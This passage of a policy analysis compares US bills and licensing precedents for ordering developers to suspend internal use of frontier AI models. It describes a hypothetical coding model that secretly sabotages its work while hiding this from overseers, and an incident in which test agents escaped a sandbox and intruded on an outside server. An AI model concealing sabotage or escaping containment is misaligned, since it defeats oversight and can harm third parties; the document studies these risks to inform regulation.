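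The hypothetical coding model hides its sabotage from its overseers during ordinary work, which is a covered incident under the bill even though nobody has been hurt. If its developer earned enough from other AI products, and DHS's broader reading prevailed, the department could order the model shut down. But the bill does not mention training, so the developer might still train the successor on data the older model had already produced.

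The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. That would be unusually fast. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

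The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only one of these federal bills that expressly lets an authority stop internal use. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* calls this provision unique, but its summary mentions only development and deployment, not internal use.

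The emergency power applies to any developer that has started to train a frontier model, whatever its revenue. Unlike the Kill Switch Act and most of SB 53's duties on internal use, it would therefore cover a start-up with a powerful model and no customers. However, a model meets the definition of a frontier model only if someone offers or uses it in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer might argue that private research is not commerce, but American courts interpret that term broadly.

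An order would work in two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the secretary could issue it without warning. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, but the secretary could renew it as often as the facts justified.

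The order could cover a single purpose, such as cybersecurity testing, or a particular group of users. It would automatically extend to fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model. It would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the stopped model's outputs, so a developer could not pass that work on to a successor. If a successor were already in training, its developer might argue that the order came too late to cover it.

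Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to 10 years in prison. The secretary could only suspend or restrict certain activities, and storing a model is not one of them, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storage. The bill therefore gives the secretary no power to order a model's deletion.

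The threshold for an order is high. The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as SB 53 does, by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but an order also requires the risk to be "present or impending". Early in July, the Commerce Department might have been able to show that the incident model met this threshold, at least for a provisional order against running cybersecurity tests with any route to the internet, because agents that can break out of a sandbox might break into something more important than a dataset server.

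The department would also have been more likely to hear of the danger in time. The bill requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt, while SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. If the behaviour that staff saw in late May counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due about six weeks before the intrusion.

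The word "imminent" is the main obstacle to stopping the hypothetical coding model. The managers would argue that any disaster depends on a successor that does not exist yet. The secretary might have to wait until the successor was nearly ready, when the older model would already have done most of its work. A large enough developer, however, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its internal use of models at least every six months. An assessor with full access to the company's records could find the sabotage and recommend taking the model off safety work. The developer would have to respond, but the bill does not expressly require it to follow the advice.

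The FRONTIER Act's effect on state law may be the greatest threat to its passage. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill's discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state protections in place. The revised text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

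| Bill | Does the power depend on release? | Strongest measure against an internal model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Court injunction against use | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Only the ban on deployment | Compulsory testing | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer must sell AI, but perhaps not this model | Shutdown after an incident | Not passed |
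| FRONTIER Act | No | Suspension of development and use, renewable every 90 days | Not passed |

### Proposals for disclosure and internal control

Other proposals deal with the period before a stop order is needed. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, proposed rules for internal AI use. Such disclosure would help an authority find the hypothetical coding model, but the authority would still need a power to act on what it learned.

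*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, recommends that companies decide in advance who may use an internal system and for what, and set up a board to oversee that use. It also suggests that developers share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies. These controls could work well at a company that wants them. But the managers in the hypothetical kept the model running after seeing an audit, and an internal board might have done the same.

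Kwon and Casper's analysis of gaps in current law suggests that a stronger statute would have to name internal use explicitly, require a new assessment when a system changes substantially, and give somebody outside the company access to the facts. The FRONTIER Act clearly names internal use, and it provides outside access to the facts for the largest developers. It is weaker on new assessments, because its definition of a "substantial modification" concerns changes in how a developer deploys a model, and deploying means giving third parties access.

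### Laws that control possession or activity

Laws on nuclear energy, dangerous pathogens and genetically modified organisms already let authorities stop work that involves no sale.

American companies and universities need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to possess or operate a reactor, even one they use only for research. The commission can suspend or revoke the licence, with immediate effect if public safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. In extreme cases, the commission can also take back nuclear material or have the facility run under its control.

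A similar licence for frontier models would let an authority act on the warning signs at OpenAI without proving that a disaster was near. But nuclear material is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation, while a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes. The chips that run a model are more like nuclear material because they are expensive, easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers. A licence to operate a very large cluster would therefore be easier to enforce than a licence to possess a model's weights.

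The American rules on "select agents" cover a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of them. If the government suspends or revokes the registration, the laboratory must stop the work, secure its stocks and follow instructions for disposing of them, which can include destroying them. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted select-agent work at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because the institute had failed to decontaminate wastewater properly, although the agency knew of no harm to the public.

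The rules on listed pathogens are probably the best existing precedent for a deletion order, because they treat keeping a dangerous thing as a risk in itself. Pathogens are also more like model weights than uranium is, because they can multiply. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. OpenAI similarly overlooked a copy of its model, though it found the copy within days. The comparison fails when it comes to deciding what to list. Scientists know from outbreaks and experiments what Ebola does, but nobody knows exactly what a new model can do until it exists, and further training can change what it can do.

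The EU's directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, adopted in its current form in 2009, regulates work with these organisms according to its risk. A laboratory assesses its work and places it in one of four classes, each with stricter containment than the last. It must notify the national authority before first using its premises for such work, and needs consent before starting any work in the two highest classes. If new information changes the risk assessment, the authority can require the laboratory to change its methods, suspend the work or end it.

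These rules would suit the incident model well. OpenAI would have had to state in advance how it kept its agents in the sandbox. When the agents reached the internet, it would have had to tell the authority, which could have suspended the tests without waiting for a victim. The rules would suit the coding model less well, because containment depends on a model being able to do its job inside the sandbox, and a coding model is useful because the code and training data it produces go into other systems.

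### Harm to research and vague thresholds

Researchers might fear that an authority would stop work that makes models safer. Finding out whether a model can hack requires letting it try, and learning how to correct a misaligned model requires studying one. There is a precedent for this worry. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause also affected some surveillance and vaccine projects, and officials later let several of them resume.

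But a stop order need not stop every use of a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict one use and allow others, so researchers could keep examining the coding model after it lost access to the company's code. Exempting all research would be worse, because the July intrusion began in a test. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, which protects research but makes it unclear whether the bill would apply to a case like the July intrusion.

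The thresholds are a more serious weakness. Both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would cover models based on the computing power used to develop them, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could gradually fall outside the law.

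"Imminent catastrophic risk" is also vague, and two reasonable officials could disagree about whether the coding model presents one. But safety laws often rely on broad standards, because legislators cannot foresee every hazard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works to a standard of "adequate protection" and fills in the details through rules and decisions. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need expert staff. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill gives its new office a long list of duties, many due within 180 days, but does little to establish the office.

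### Trade secrets and misuse by government

The tests and inspections that justify an order to stop a model may reveal a great deal, though the order itself reveals little. The Risk Evaluation Act carries the most risk because it would let the Energy Department demand the model's weights. A developer's security may be better than the government's, and a central store of every company's weights would be an exceptional target for spies. In 2020 the department found that hackers had reached its business networks through compromised software from the company SolarWinds.

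Officials could reduce the risk to trade secrets by testing models on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act allows developers to impose reasonable security rules on their outside assessors, and the Kill Switch Act exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws. With protections like these, the risk to trade secrets hardly justifies ruling out inspections, though they should be designed carefully.

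Political misuse is harder to guard against. An official who can stop a company's most valuable model can punish that company for its opinions or favour a competitor. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the government can act quickly and with little explanation. A power over internal models would be easier to abuse than a power over products, because the public might never learn of an order.

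The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish the order with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, so the government could have less freedom in this respect than it has now. Officials could still try to avoid the restriction by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage.

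The FRONTIER Act's weak point is the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary had issued a final one. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could begin and end before a judge could consider whether the facts supported it. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it lets a company go straight to an appeals court. A court could hear such a challenge in private within days without suspending the order, which would protect developers with little loss of safety.

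### Relocation and hidden copies

A developer facing a stop order might move the model to a country without such a law. This would be difficult for a company like OpenAI, because an American order binds the company wherever its servers are. The FRONTIER Act extends its orders to affiliates and successors, so moving the weights to a foreign subsidiary would not avoid the order. The company would also have to move its management, staff and ownership, and find enough advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department could also use export controls to block the transfer.

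The risk that developers will relocate is a stronger objection to strict rules in smaller markets. If Ireland alone adopted a licensing law, the hypothetical developer could close its Dublin office and continue its work in California. Over several years, new companies might also choose to start in places with weaker rules. This is a reason to coordinate laws among the few countries with large clusters, and to keep the burden on harmless models low.

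Checking that a developer has obeyed is difficult even if the model hasn't been moved. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to verify compliance through audits, data from the company's systems, on-site inspections or other forensic checks. Inspectors could probably tell whether hundreds of engineers were still using a large model, because the work would appear in the logs and occupy many chips. They would find it much harder to detect a few researchers running it occasionally under another name.

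Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted, so an order to stop using a model is more practical than an order to delete it, and authorities would have to rely partly on whistleblowers and the threat of prison. Financial and environmental regulators face the same difficulty with hidden accounts and illegal dumping. Even imperfect enforcement makes violations riskier, and a large developer that violated an order would have to trust many employees to keep it secret.

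### Whether existing law and voluntary action are enough

Opponents of a new power can point out that OpenAI shut down the incident model without an order. A developer knows its own systems best and can act faster than an agency. It also has reasons to act, since it could otherwise face lawsuits, lose customers and attract stricter laws. The federal government can already pressure a company through export controls and contracts, as it did with Anthropic, and the states require reports.

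Supporters reply that these reasons are not a guarantee. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law ensures that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's record supports both sides. Its voluntary action limited the damage after the attack, but the company had failed to prevent the attack because it resumed the tests despite its own warnings.

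A new power might not have prevented it either, because an authority would first have had to learn of the warnings and understand them. The case for legislation is stronger for the hypothetical coding model, because its managers have a commercial reason to tolerate the fault and little reason under existing law to stop before they release the successor.

The least intrusive power that would help is the power to suspend a model briefly, subject to review, when the developer's own evidence shows that the model is deceiving its overseers, without requiring proof of an impending disaster. The FRONTIER Act has most of the necessary procedure but sets the threshold too high for this case. The Kill Switch Act treats concealment as enough, but it excludes any developer that does not sell AI. A bill that combined the FRONTIER Act's broad coverage with the Kill Switch Act's trigger would let an authority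 halt the coding model while an independent party repeated the safety tests, which would delay the developer by perhaps a few weeks.
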